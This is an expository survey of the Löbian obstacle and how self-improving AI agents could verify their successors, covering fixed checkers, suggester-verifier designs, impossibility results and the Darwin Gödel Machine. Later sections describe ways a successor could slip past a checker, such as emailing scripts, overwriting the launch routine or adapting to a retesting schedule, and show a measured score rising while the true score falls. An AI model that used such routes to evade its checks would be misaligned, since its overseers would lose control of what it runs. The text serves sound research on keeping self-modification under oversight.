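So when a successor proves something about κ, the predecessor may conclude the same thing about κ − 1. Suppose each agent acts only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. The predecessor takes one step to switch the successor on and trusts the successor's proof for the remaining κ − 1 steps. If the predecessor can show that its own step is safe, it has shown that all κ steps are safe. The successor can approve a third agent in the same way, with the same theory, and this can continue indefinitely.

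The enlarged theory is consistent if all of T's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers. When κ = 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. If all the axioms hold when κ is some number n, then everything the theory proves about κ is true of n, which is what the new axioms require when κ is n + 1. The axioms therefore hold when κ is any whole number, and from outside we can see that the agents are safe for any number of steps. The agents themselves cannot prove this, and it is hard to say what it would mean for an agent to plan for κ steps when κ has no specific value.

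### Assertible instead of true

Weaver weakened what the predecessor has to conclude. Informally, a sentence is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Weaver's axioms let an agent infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. Weaver also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false.

The system stays consistent because it lacks the return step, which would infer that a sentence is true from its being assertible. Let M be the sentence "M is not assertible." If M were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts what it states, so M is false. With the return step, if M were assertible it would also be true, and therefore not assertible. M then could not be assertible, which is what it states, so it would be true as well as false.

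Without that step, the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. One axiom states that the main axioms are assertible, and the rules of inference, applied to assertible sentences, yield only assertible sentences. If an agent may act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A, it can rely on its assistant's report, and this also resolves Weaver's other two cases.

Weaver proves that if the underlying theory is sound, the extended system never declares a false statement of arithmetic assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. Adding the claim "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic produces no contradiction, but Weaver shows that extending the resulting theory yields "0 = 1 is assertible." The axioms then make every other sentence assertible too, so an agent following the new rule could justify any action. The agent still cannot establish from within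 that its starting theory is sound.

Approving a successor that acts for itself is harder, because the predecessor must vouch for every judgment the successor might make. Weaver uses a decreasing sequence of unspecified numbers, κ₁, κ₂ and so on. An agent with the number κ₁ acts only if it can prove that the goal is assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). Its successor proves one layer fewer, κ₂, and the predecessor's trust in the successor adds the missing layer. But counting down from any ordinary whole number eventually reaches zero, so an endless sequence of this kind exists only in a nonstandard sense. Weaver doubts that the problem as posed has any standard solution and suggests the easier alternative of letting the successor think but not act.

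### Probabilities instead of proofs

All these agents reason by proof. The announcement of the tiling paper acknowledges that this is far from how a realistic AI would work, and compares the research to describing how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess, which is a long way from building Deep Blue. One commenter objected that self-improving AI could take so many forms that work on this model would probably never apply. Another replied that a first model at least lets people say exactly where it fails. For example, its reasoning doesn't carry over to agents that maximize expected utility, because new facts can lower a probability but can't invalidate a proof.

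Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász replaced truth with probability. Their work came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which says that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth. As *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains, a system might still contain accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Writing P(φ) for the probability it gives to φ, the rule is

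> if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The only probability the system can stably assign to the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%" is exactly 30%. If it assigned 20%, the rule would make it assign 100% to the claim that the probability was below 30%, and therefore to the sentence itself. If it assigned 40%, the rule would make it assign 0% to the sentence. The system can determine the stable value to any desired precision, but it cannot determine whether the value is slightly below 30%, and it assigns that possibility a probability of 30%.

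A fixed-point theorem shows that such probabilities exist, but not how to compute them. The announcement said that the obstacle remained, since nobody had yet specified a computable version or a self-modifying agent that used it. A commenter pointed out that the rule doesn't constrain decisions enough. In their example, a sentence H has a probability of 10% and says that its own probability is below 10%. One option pays 10 if H is false and nothing otherwise, and the other always pays 5. The first option's expected payoff seems to be 9. But if an agent is almost certain that it will take the second option, the rule allows it to believe that H would probably be true if it took the first, and therefore to take the second.

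### Beliefs without introspection

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) removed one of the rules used in Löb's proof. In standard logics of knowledge and belief, an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. This rule, the counterpart of internal checking, makes these logics inconsistent when combined with self-referential sentences and the other usual rules. Ahrenbach's agents can believe something without believing that they believe it, so the derivation of Löb's theorem for their beliefs no longer works.

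But Ahrenbach's logics also contain a knowledge operator, K, and keep two common rules for it. Whatever an agent knows is true, and agents know every theorem. These rules lead to a shorter contradiction that doesn't use introspection. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N." If the agent knew N, then N would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know N. This conclusion is N itself, so N is a theorem and the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. Logicians call this the *knower paradox*. It makes both proposed logics inconsistent if they allow self-referential sentences about knowledge, as Ahrenbach insists a logic for reflective agents must.

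This argument does not apply to the belief operator because the operator lacks the rule that beliefs are true. But a predecessor would need to apply that rule to its successor's conclusions. The proof-based agents cannot drop internal checking either, because it holds for ordinary provability in any theory like T.

### Undecidability is a separate limit

Recent work on self-improvement still treats the obstacle as binding. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists it and Rice's theorem as two formal barriers. The paper studies programs that simulate themselves for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and then rewrite their own code. It gets past both barriers by accepting approximate trust in the successor over the same number of steps. This avoids the need for a general proof, but, as with any simulation, the successor may misbehave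 one step later. Moser and colleagues cite the obstacle only as related work, because their own impossibility result is of the same type as Rice's theorem.

Rice's theorem and Löb's theorem set different limits, but they are easy to confuse because both proofs rely on self-reference and both seem to imply that an agent cannot verify its successor. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide every case. In the earlier example, a successor deleted a file if and only if some other program halted. Neither program had to reason about anything, so Löb's theorem played no part. Löb's theorem blocks one particular argument for trust, even where every question involved is decidable. Weaver's machine can always check whether its assistant's proof is correct, but it cannot skip the check on the ground that whatever the assistant proves is true.

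The remedies differ too. Allowing a checker to answer "unsure" gets around Rice's theorem, but it doesn't justify assuming that what T proves is true. Moving to T+1 justifies that assumption, but no stronger theory makes an undecidable property decidable.

Both theorems leave open whether a particular successor can be verified. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes too far when it argues from undecidability that no agent with limited resources can certify that it or its successor has general intelligence, as the paper defines it. The lack of a method that works for every program doesn't rule out a proof about one of them. For example, the heater program whose last line caps its output at 100 is easy to verify, although no checker can decide the same question for all programs. That proof also doesn't assume that whatever the successor proves is true, so bounding a successor's behavior looks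 like a way around the Löbian obstacle.

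## Whether over-approximation avoids the self-reference limit

In an online discussion in November 2013, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, argued that over-approximation could avoid the self-reference limit. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, replied that program analysis solves a different problem from the one MIRI was working on. Steinhardt was describing how an AI could approve its next version, while Fallenstein wanted to know how anyone could trust the millionth version.

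### Steinhardt's argument

Steinhardt began with the fact that people routinely prove things about programs, although the general problem is undecidable. The argument then went roughly as follows:

1. An AI can afford an analyzer that sometimes gives up. If the analyzer is unsure about one modification, the AI can propose another.
2. The AI therefore never has to settle the question for arbitrary programs. It chooses its own successor, and it can choose one that is easy to analyze.
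3. Over-approximation makes the analysis tractable. Divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces, and draw an arrow from one piece to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. Questions about the resulting diagram are decidable.
4. Restricting an AI to such successors need not cripple it, because these techniques have worked very well on fairly complex systems.

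A room heater illustrates the third step. The temperature, in whole degrees, rises by one each minute when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. The successor turns the heater on whenever the temperature is below 20. Temperatures below 18 count as cold, 18 to 22 as comfortable, and above 22 as hot. Each temperature below 17 leads to another cold one, and 17 leads to 18, so there are arrows from cold to cold and from cold to comfortable. Every comfortable temperature leads to another comfortable one. No arrow goes from cold or comfortable to hot, so a room that starts cold never becomes hot.

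The same diagram cannot be used to prove that the room ever becomes comfortable. The arrow from cold to cold allows a path that stays cold forever, although a room at 10 degrees reaches 18 in eight minutes. This weakness affects Steinhardt's example, where the goal is to prove that from some point on the new version always achieves more utility than the old one would have. An over-approximation can prove such a claim, but a single spurious loop is enough to cause a false alarm.

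### Fallenstein's reply

Fallenstein agreed that undecidability doesn't make program analysis useless, and added that MIRI's interest in Löb's theorem had nothing to do with undecidability. Steinhardt had also suggested accepting any modification that comes with a proof of safety. Fallenstein said MIRI's work started from this same rule. A problem arises when an AI that follows the rule builds another AI that follows it too.

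An analyzer works from the details of a program, such as a counter that falls by one on each pass through a loop. The designers of the first AI cannot examine the millionth descendant this way, because its code doesn't exist yet. The descendant before it, which will be much smarter than the designers, will write that code using principles they don't understand. They have to infer that the millionth descendant is safe from the fact that its builder builds only safe AIs, which in turn follows from how that builder was made, and so on back to the first AI. Fallenstein argued that the first AI needs the same kind of reasoning to approve the second, because it cannot understand its distant descendants either. It must conclude that anything its successor proves safe is safe, and Löb's theorem blocks that conclusion.

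Fallenstein also suspected that Steinhardt was using this inference without noticing. Anyone who is comfortable with an AI that changes itself only after proving the change safe is assuming that a change it proves safe really is safe. Steinhardt doubted this, and objected that MIRI had given no concrete examples of the obstacle, while the examples from verification were evidence against it. Humans also predict their own behavior fairly well without running into Löb's theorem.

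Fallenstein responded with a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent by making billions of small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected that, with ordinary careful reasoning, the emulation would either lose its original values or stop early because it could not be confident enough in each change. Steinhardt thought that some other form of reasoning, closer to human reasoning than to logic, might be safe enough, and the two did not reach agreement.

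Another participant had written a verifier for Microsoft's .NET platform, which works out what types of data could be on a program's stack at each instruction. The programmer had designed the general form of the proof, and the verifier only filled in the details. This participant concluded that analyzers avoid the limit set by Löb's theorem because they are not general-purpose provers and do not assert their own soundness. But an AI limited to forms of proof supplied by humans would have large gaps in its abilities.

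### A robot with a veto

A further comment proposed a test case in which a robot arm bakes cakes in a box that also contains a puppy and a red button that kills the puppy if pressed. A veto module blocks every plan that has a non-negligible chance of pressing the button and every plan whose effects it cannot predict. In this test case, the module, the operating system and the hardware have no bugs. The cakes are mediocre, so the designers let the planner rewrite the robot's program, subject to the same veto. Is the puppy still safe, and can the robot still improve? Would the module allow it to replace bubble sort, a slow way of sorting a list, with the faster merge sort?

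A module that could predict only arm movements would block every rewrite because it could not predict what the new program would do. If it could analyze code, whether it blocked a rewrite would depend on which part of the program changed.

| Proposed change | What the module must establish |
|---|---|
| The planner uses merge sort | Every command to the arm still passes through the veto module |
| A much smarter planner replaces the old one | The same |
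| The veto module uses merge sort | The new module gives the same verdict as the old one on every plan |
| The veto module predicts the paths of thrown tools and so blocks fewer plans | None of the newly allowed plans presses the button |
| The robot removes the veto module | The planner itself never produces a plan that presses the button |

The first two changes resemble replacing the planner in the spending program. A faulty merge sort might ruin the cakes, but it could not hurt the puppy as long as the planner cannot alter the module, so the proof does not need to mention sorting. The third change requires an ordinary proof that two sorting methods give the same result. The robot can improve a great deal without raising any question about self-trust. Weaver considered a similar restriction on which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, as a way to reduce the problem of approving a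 successor to the easier one of trusting an assistant.

The last two changes are harder to verify because the old module's verdicts are no longer enough. Only the fourth brings back the problem posed by Löb's theorem, if the module's successor relies on proofs as strong as the module's own.

### A chain with one fixed checker

The robot's example suggests a general construction that meets much of Fallenstein's objection. Let V be a checker that never changes. The machine has a single launch routine, which runs V on any program submitted to it and starts the program only if V accepts. Replacing a program with a modified version of itself also counts as a launch. V is designed to be sound in the following sense:

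> If V accepts a program, then (1) the program takes only permitted actions, and (2) it can start other programs only through the launch routine.

V can check condition 2 without knowing which programs the successor will submit. It only has to confirm that the successor has no other way to start code, just as the analysis of the spending program had to confirm that every purchase passed through the clamp.

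Suppose somebody proves, in a theory T, that V is sound and that the launch routine works as described. If V accepts the first program, then by condition 2 V accepts every program it starts. By induction on the number of launches, V has accepted every descendant, and by condition 1 every descendant takes only permitted actions. This holds even for the millionth descendant, whose code nobody has seen.

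The argument has the form that Fallenstein asked for, since it derives each descendant's safety from how that descendant came to run. But no descendant has to repeat the argument. To launch another program, a descendant submits it to V. The conclusion holds even if the descendant cannot prove V sound, or believes that V is unsound.

Löb's theorem is not an obstacle because the argument does not assume that everything T proves is true. It uses an ordinary theorem about a particular program, V. For example, if V is an interval analyzer, its soundness follows from the soundness of its transfer functions, which Peano arithmetic can prove. A descendant that reasons in Peano arithmetic could also prove V sound, but does not need to.

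The construction works even if V is as strong as T. Suppose V accepts any program that comes with a proof in T that the program satisfies conditions 1 and 2. V is sound only if such proofs are always right. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about every program only if it proves that every program satisfies the conditions, including programs that obviously don't. The designers therefore need the stronger theory T+1 to prove V sound. They need it only once, whereas agents that each had to justify the next needed T+100 for a hundred successors. Escaping the obstacle therefore doesn't require V to be as weak as ordinary analyzers, only that no program in the chain has to prove V sound.

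The induction shows that each program meets the specification, but the specification may not restrict what the programs do together. If V limits each program to spending $100, an accepted program could start ten others that each spend another $100. To limit total spending, the specification has to refer to something the programs share, such as a single account, and permit a purchase only if the total spent from that account stays within the limit.

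### Replacing the checker

Problems arise when a descendant develops a better checker, V′, but some improvements leave the argument intact. A descendant may become better at finding successors that V accepts, or at writing them in a form that V can analyze, without changing V. It may also replace V with a faster checker that accepts only programs V would have accepted. Comparing the two checkers' answers is enough to approve that replacement, without showing again that V is sound.

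If V′ accepts programs that V rejects, the argument can no longer rely on V's soundness and needs a separate proof that V′ is sound. The designers could allow for this in advance by adding a clause that lets the launch routine also use any new checker that comes with a proof in T of its soundness. They again need T+1 to show that this clause is safe, but only once. Descendants could then add any number of abstract domains, each with a proof that its transfer functions are sound.

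Löb's theorem applies again when a descendant tries to replace the launch routine itself with another that contains the same clause. To approve the replacement in T, it would have to prove that every checker T proves sound is actually sound. T can prove that only if it proves every checker sound, including one that accepts everything. The descendants can keep the original routine, but then T permanently limits which new checkers they can adopt. Even without this limit, every sound checker rejects some programs that would be improvements.

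*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a partial solution that suits safety properties. It uses an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory can prove that the next one is right about statements of the form "for every number ℓ, such-and-such holds," where a computer can check each case. An example is "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world within its first ℓ steps," provided the environment is computable. The claim that a checker for a safety property is sound can also take this form. A launch routine based on one theory could therefore approve a replacement based on the next, and so on without end.

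These replacements cannot keep getting stronger. Suppose the next theory could prove the current one consistent. Consistency has the required form, because it means that for every ℓ, ℓ does not encode a proof of a contradiction. The current theory could therefore adopt the next theory's conclusion and prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Another option is to give up proof at this point. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses heuristic estimators, which revise their estimates as they receive new arguments. Such an estimator might change its estimate given only the fact that a persuasive argument exists, without the argument itself. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out. But the estimates remain open to revision, and a predecessor may find a flaw in its reasons for approving a checker only after the checker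 has let a dangerous program run.

### Changes that carry proofs

Amin's proposal for programs that rewrite their own interpreters has much the same structure as the fixed-checker chain. Each change comes with a proof that it only extends the interpreter, and a *gate* checks this proof before the change takes effect. An extension of an extension is still an extension, so, as in the chain, checking each change separately is enough to show by induction that any number of accepted changes only extend the original interpreter.

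Amin's design also allows changes to the gate. The interpreter runs inside another interpreter, which may run inside a third. The rules for accepting changes at one level are data at the level above, and a program can modify them only through that higher level's gate. The proof checker at the bottom, the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, remains fixed and trusted. This allows more freedom than a single unchangeable V, but replacing the kernel with an equally strong one would still require a reason to believe the new kernel's proofs. Amin's open problems include the proof theory of repeated reflection and the question of which systems and gates are inherently incompatible.

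This works because the property being checked, whether a change extends the old interpreter, depends on the two interpreters and not on how wisely later programs will use the new one. The same architecture has problems when approval depends on the value of everything a successor will do.

### Suggesters and verifiers

Fallenstein and Soares show this with a *suggester-verifier* agent. Its fallback policy gives a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. An intelligent but untrusted component, the suggester, may propose a different action along with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action if the verifier accepts the proof as valid, and the default otherwise. If T's theorems are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is. The design is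 very similar to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that can rewrite any part of itself after proving that the rewrite is useful.

Now suppose the suggester proposes to replace the agent with a new version of the same design, which has its own suggester and its own fallback policy. To justify this in T, the suggester can argue in three steps:

1. If the new version always followed its own fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the old agent's default action.
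2. Whenever the new version departs from its fallback policy, it has a proof that the chosen action is at least as good.
3. Therefore the new version does at least as well as its fallback policy, and the replacement is at least as good as the old default.

The first step is a claim about the environment, and the second follows from the new version's code. The third step assumes that the new version's proofs are true. If the new version also uses T, then by Löb's theorem, T can prove this assumption only if it already proves that every possible action, after every observation, is at least as good as the new fallback, so the suggester would have to show that the new fallback policy is the worst possible policy.

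The fixed-checker chain avoids this step because it permits launching any program that V accepts. In the suggester-verifier design, the value of a launch depends on everything the new program will do, so the proof must establish something about the quality of the program's future decisions.

A team led by Ramana Kumar tried to find out how far theory of this kind was from working software. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, reports that the team worked in a toy environment called Botworld with a theorem prover for higher-order logic, and used the idea of proving an action safe for an unspecified number of steps. Kumar said that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection turned out to be a massive undertaking. The team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned more about what a prototype agent would require.

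An outside reviewer of earlier work in this project noted that it included no realistic example of a self-updating program, and apparently no executable checker for proofs represented inside the logic. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with that overview and said the follow-up was slow going. Another reviewer suggested letting an agent improve some of its components as long as they kept certain fairly weak properties, which is close to the fixed-checker chain. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help.

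That reply makes sense given MIRI's goal. Soares explained that the researchers wanted to understand how a reasoner can sensibly rely on reasoning like its own, and did not expect to build practical AI systems out of theorem provers. A fixed checker avoids their question, but that may be good enough for someone who only needs to keep successors from taking forbidden actions. Soares also agreed with a reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not face similar problems, though MIRI was still trying to make that intuition precise.

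### Goals that require something to happen

Prohibitions work well for the chain because one check can cover each program's actions. Suppose instead that the goal is for some program in the chain to eventually press a harmless button. We could design V to accept a program if it either presses the button or launches another program that V accepts. Every program in an endless chain could meet this condition by launching the next one, and no program would ever press the button.

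Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. In their version, an agent can press the button now or wait and face the same choice at the next step. If it trusts its future reasoning, it can argue that its future self will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later, so waiting seems fine. The same argument works at every later step, so the agent waits forever.

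An agent that reasons in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot make this argument because it cannot assume that its future proofs are true, so it presses the button if that is its fallback policy. The Löbian obstacle prevents a bad decision here as well as some good ones elsewhere, and any attempt to remove it must avoid reintroducing the paradox. Probabilities don't necessarily help, because almost the same paradox arises in the probabilistic system of Christiano and colleagues.

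A countdown solves the button problem for the fixed-checker chain. Each program gets a whole number, and V accepts a program only if it presses the button itself or hands over to an accepted program with a smaller number. If the first program has the number 50, one of them must press the button after at most 50 handovers. If each program also has a time limit, pressing the button by the deadline is a safety property, since a missed deadline shows up after finitely many steps. However, the designers have to choose the deadline in advance, and V must be able to tell that the final program will succeed, which is easy if the goal is to press a button but may be as hard as finding the cure if the goal is to cure a disease.

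### Changes that bypass the checker

The induction is over launches, so it covers only programs that start through the launch routine. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) models an agent whose environment computes its code and can modify it. A hardware fault might alter one instruction of an accepted program, or an intruder might overwrite the launch routine. V's verdict on the original program, even if correct, does not apply to the altered one.

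Fallenstein and Soares allow for this by including a probability that the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down, and a separate expected utility for that case. This does not establish how likely a breakdown is. Even a small risk at each launch adds up over a long chain, as it does when each approval rests on testing.

A program may also start code elsewhere through actions that look harmless, such as emailing a script to a person who then runs it or saving a file that another machine later executes. The new program would effectively be a descendant that V had never examined. To rule this out, V would have to treat such messages and files as possible program launches. The analysis would then have to cover more of the outside world as the successor communicates more with it.

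### An analyzer run on its own code

Steinhardt pointed out that analyzers accept arbitrary programs as input, so they can analyze themselves like any other program. An analyzer may be able to show that its own code never divides by zero, never reads past the end of an array, or never writes outside its report file. This is useful because a crash or a stray write could corrupt its verdicts.

Checking the analyzer's code for runtime errors does not show that the analyzer is sound. Suppose a programmer has mistakenly written the interval rule for addition as [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b]. The faulty code may run without crashing, and an analysis of it for divisions by zero could correctly find none. Detecting the mistake requires a specification of what the analyzer's answers mean, namely that every program it accepts behaves as required. Intervals and octagons cannot express this claim, because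 it concerns all programs and all their possible runs.

Even if an analyzer could express the claim that it is sound, its own approval would be poor evidence, because a checker that accepts everything would accept that claim too. A proof that others can examine is better evidence, but a sufficiently strong checker has no such proof in its own theory. Suppose a checker V accepts every safety claim that its theory T proves. If V is sound, T must be consistent, because an inconsistent T would prove every program safe. A proof in T that V is sound would therefore let T prove its own consistency, which is possible only if T is inconsistent. An interval analyzer does not face this limit, because Peano arithmetic is much stronger than the analyzer and can prove it sound.

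## What a checker that always halts must give up

A fixed checker avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it still has to give an answer for every program it receives. By Rice's theorem, no such checker can always answer correctly. For any given checker, Moser and colleagues construct a program on which it fails, then ask what happens if the predecessor lowers its demands. They study improvement instead of safety. Their checker compares the current program *p* with a candidate *q*, which counts as an improvement if it scores higher than *p*. A checker is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

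### A candidate that consults its checker

The scoring rule can be very simple. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually halts and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that any candidate scoring 1 is an improvement. Let V be any checker that always halts, and consider this candidate:

```
q:  run V on the pair (p, q)
    if V accepts, output 0
    if V does not accept, output 1
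```

V always halts, so it either accepts *q* or rejects it. If V accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*, so V is unsound. If V rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and V has missed an improvement, so V is incomplete.

To run V on itself, *q* needs access to its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible. By the theorem, for any computable transformation of programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. Here the transformation takes a program *e* and returns a program that runs V on (p, e) and then behaves contrary to the verdict. Applying the theorem to this transformation gives *q*.

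The argument applies to any score, however sophisticated, that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Examples include success rates on a benchmark and expected rewards in a simulated world.

The same construction works for prohibitions. Suppose a candidate deletes a file if the checker V accepts it and does nothing otherwise. A sound V has to refuse this candidate, so the candidate does nothing and is harmless. An analyzer that computes an over-approximation would also refuse the candidate, because the analyzer would follow both branches and find the deletion in one of them.

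### Searching, randomness and secrecy

A predecessor may not need a correct verdict on every candidate, since one good successor is enough. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a *searcher*, which receives a generator that lists candidates one after another. The searcher must return an improvement if the list contains one, and must never return anything that isn't an improvement. It can even read the generator's code.

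This is still impossible if the searcher must always halt and work for every generator. A counterexample is a generator that lists *q* first and *p* in every later position. This time *q* runs the searcher on that same generator, outputs 0 if the searcher returns *q*, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*. Otherwise *q* outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so the searcher has missed it.

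This result does not rule out Steinhardt's suggestion that an AI propose another modification when its analyzer is unsure. The theorem covers a searcher that must handle every generator, including adversarial ones, but a predecessor that writes its own candidates can choose a generator whose programs are easy to analyze.

Random choices don't help either. Suppose a checker flips coins and answers correctly with probability at least two thirds on every pair of programs. If it halts however the coins fall, it can encounter only finitely many sequences of flips on a given pair. An ordinary program could try them all, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if that is at least one half. This program would be sound and complete without randomness, which is impossible.

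The predecessor could also hide the checker's code. A proposer who doesn't know the code can't write *q* on purpose, but *q* still exists, so the checker still cannot be both sound and complete. Secrecy also becomes less effective in practice, because each verdict or reviewer's comment that the proposer sees makes the next verdict easier to predict. Secrecy mainly matters for unsound checkers, because a proposer who knows all of a sound checker's code still cannot get a bad candidate past it.

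The theorems cover only automated checkers. They don't apply to a checker that relies on a person for a decision, though the person may also be wrong.

### How many improvements a sound checker misses

If V is sound, it cannot accept *q*, so it misses a real improvement. The designers could add *q* to a list of exceptions that V accepts without analysis, but the extended checker would fail on a new candidate built from its own code. No finite list is enough, because if a sound checker that always halts missed only finitely many improvements, adding them all to the list would make it complete, which is impossible.

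Perhaps the proposer could help by supplying a proof that the candidate is better. The checker then only has to verify the proof in some fixed, sound formal system, so it always halts. Moser and colleagues show that even this checker misses infinitely many improvements. Their argument can be unpacked as follows:

1. A computer can list every improvement that the system can prove, by going through all possible proofs in order.
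2. If only finitely many real improvements lacked a proof, we could add them to the program that produces the list, which would then list every real improvement.
3. Let *q* now be a program that outputs 1 immediately. The pair (p, q) is on the complete list exactly when *p* never outputs 1.
4. To find out whether any program *p* ever outputs 1, we could run *p* and watch the list at the same time. Sooner or later either *p* would output 1 or the pair would appear.
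5. No program can answer that question for every *p*, because the answers would solve the halting problem. So there is no complete list, and infinitely many improvements have no proof.

The same reasoning applies to prohibitions, since a complete list of the programs that never delete a file would also solve the halting problem.

The refused programs may be rare even though there are infinitely many of them. Only one whole number in a million is divisible by a million, yet there are infinitely many such numbers. The candidate *q* would also be an odd choice of successor. Moser and colleagues present their theorems as worst-case results that rule out neither self-improvement nor useful checkers for restricted kinds of program. Like Rice's theorem, these results do not determine how many useful successors a sound checker would refuse.

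### Simulation with a time limit

The other option is to keep both soundness and completeness but use a score that is easier to check. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The searcher can then simulate *p* and each of the first B candidates for T steps, and return the first candidate that scores higher than *p*. It also needs a time limit on generating each candidate. Moser and colleagues prove that this searcher always halts, returns only real improvements in the time-limited score, and finds one whenever the first B candidates include one and the generator stays within its time limit.

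With T set to a million steps and ten candidates, this takes at most eleven million simulated steps, plus the time to generate the candidates. The limits can depend on the programs involved, as long as the searcher can compute them before it starts.

The self-referential candidate fails here because it runs out of time. Suppose *q* runs the searcher to completion and finishes after *t* steps, within the limit. The searcher inside *q* must simulate *q*, which takes at least *t* steps. Since *q* also does other work, it must take more than *t* steps, which is a contradiction. So *q* cannot finish within the limit and scores 0, which is no reason to return it.

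Computing the exact expected reward of a system that acts in an environment requires more than a time limit. Moser and colleagues also assume finite sets of actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a limit on computation in each round, and an environment whose probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. The checker can then work through every possible sequence of observations. With ten possible observations in each of twenty rounds, there may be 10²⁰ sequences. Someone would also have to write a program that correctly computes how the environment responds, which seems infeasible when the environment includes people.

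### Three accepted updates that halve the true score

The measured score counts the tasks a program solves within the time limit, and the true score counts those it solves eventually. A checker can be perfectly accurate about the measured score and still approve a series of harmful changes. Moser and colleagues give a general construction, and the table shows it for six tasks.

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
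|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and ruins another. The checker's score includes the speedup but doesn't drop for the ruined task, because the old program was already too slow on that task to get credit for it. The measured score therefore rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. This happens even though nobody is trying to deceive the checker and no program refers to itself.

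A longer time limit would expose the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend retesting with one from time to time. However, a proposer could adapt to the retesting schedule, and Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the true score could then fall.

### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the rewrite may even replace the machine's own proof searcher. The machine is a sound checker that must miss infinitely many improvements.

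In practice, engineers can hardly prove anything useful about whether a change to a modern AI system will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent built on a language model. Even a tool for running tests, which seems clearly useful, may confuse an agent if it was tuned for a different setup. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained and what tasks it is given, so a proof would need a theorem about the model's behavior on those tasks.

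Their Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a benchmark. It begins with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favoring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
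3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if the agent looks strong.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways to manage long inputs. The underlying language model stayed the same.

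An agent's benchmark score affects how likely it is to produce offspring, but not whether it survives. An agent that scores worse than its parent can stay in the archive and may later lead to better agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that this worked better than always building on the latest version. An archive would also limit the damage in the six-task example, because the original program would still be there if a longer test revealed the mistake.

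The method assumes that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible because modifying its own code is a coding task, but later systems don't rely on it. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine is guided by how productive whole lines of descent are. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of a set of 60 SWE-bench problems (56.7%), and that a system by Liu and colleagues solved 47 (78.3%). These systems used different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the gain comes from better self-modification.

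Other systems allow more of the process to be revised. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Hyperagents, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) discusses, can edit the procedure that produces modifications. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes how the Red Queen Gödel Machine's verifier evolves along with the programs it judges. That may keep the tests from becoming outdated, but a rising score may then partly reflect a change in the test. AIDE², by contrast, uses the defense by secrecy discussed earlier and keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

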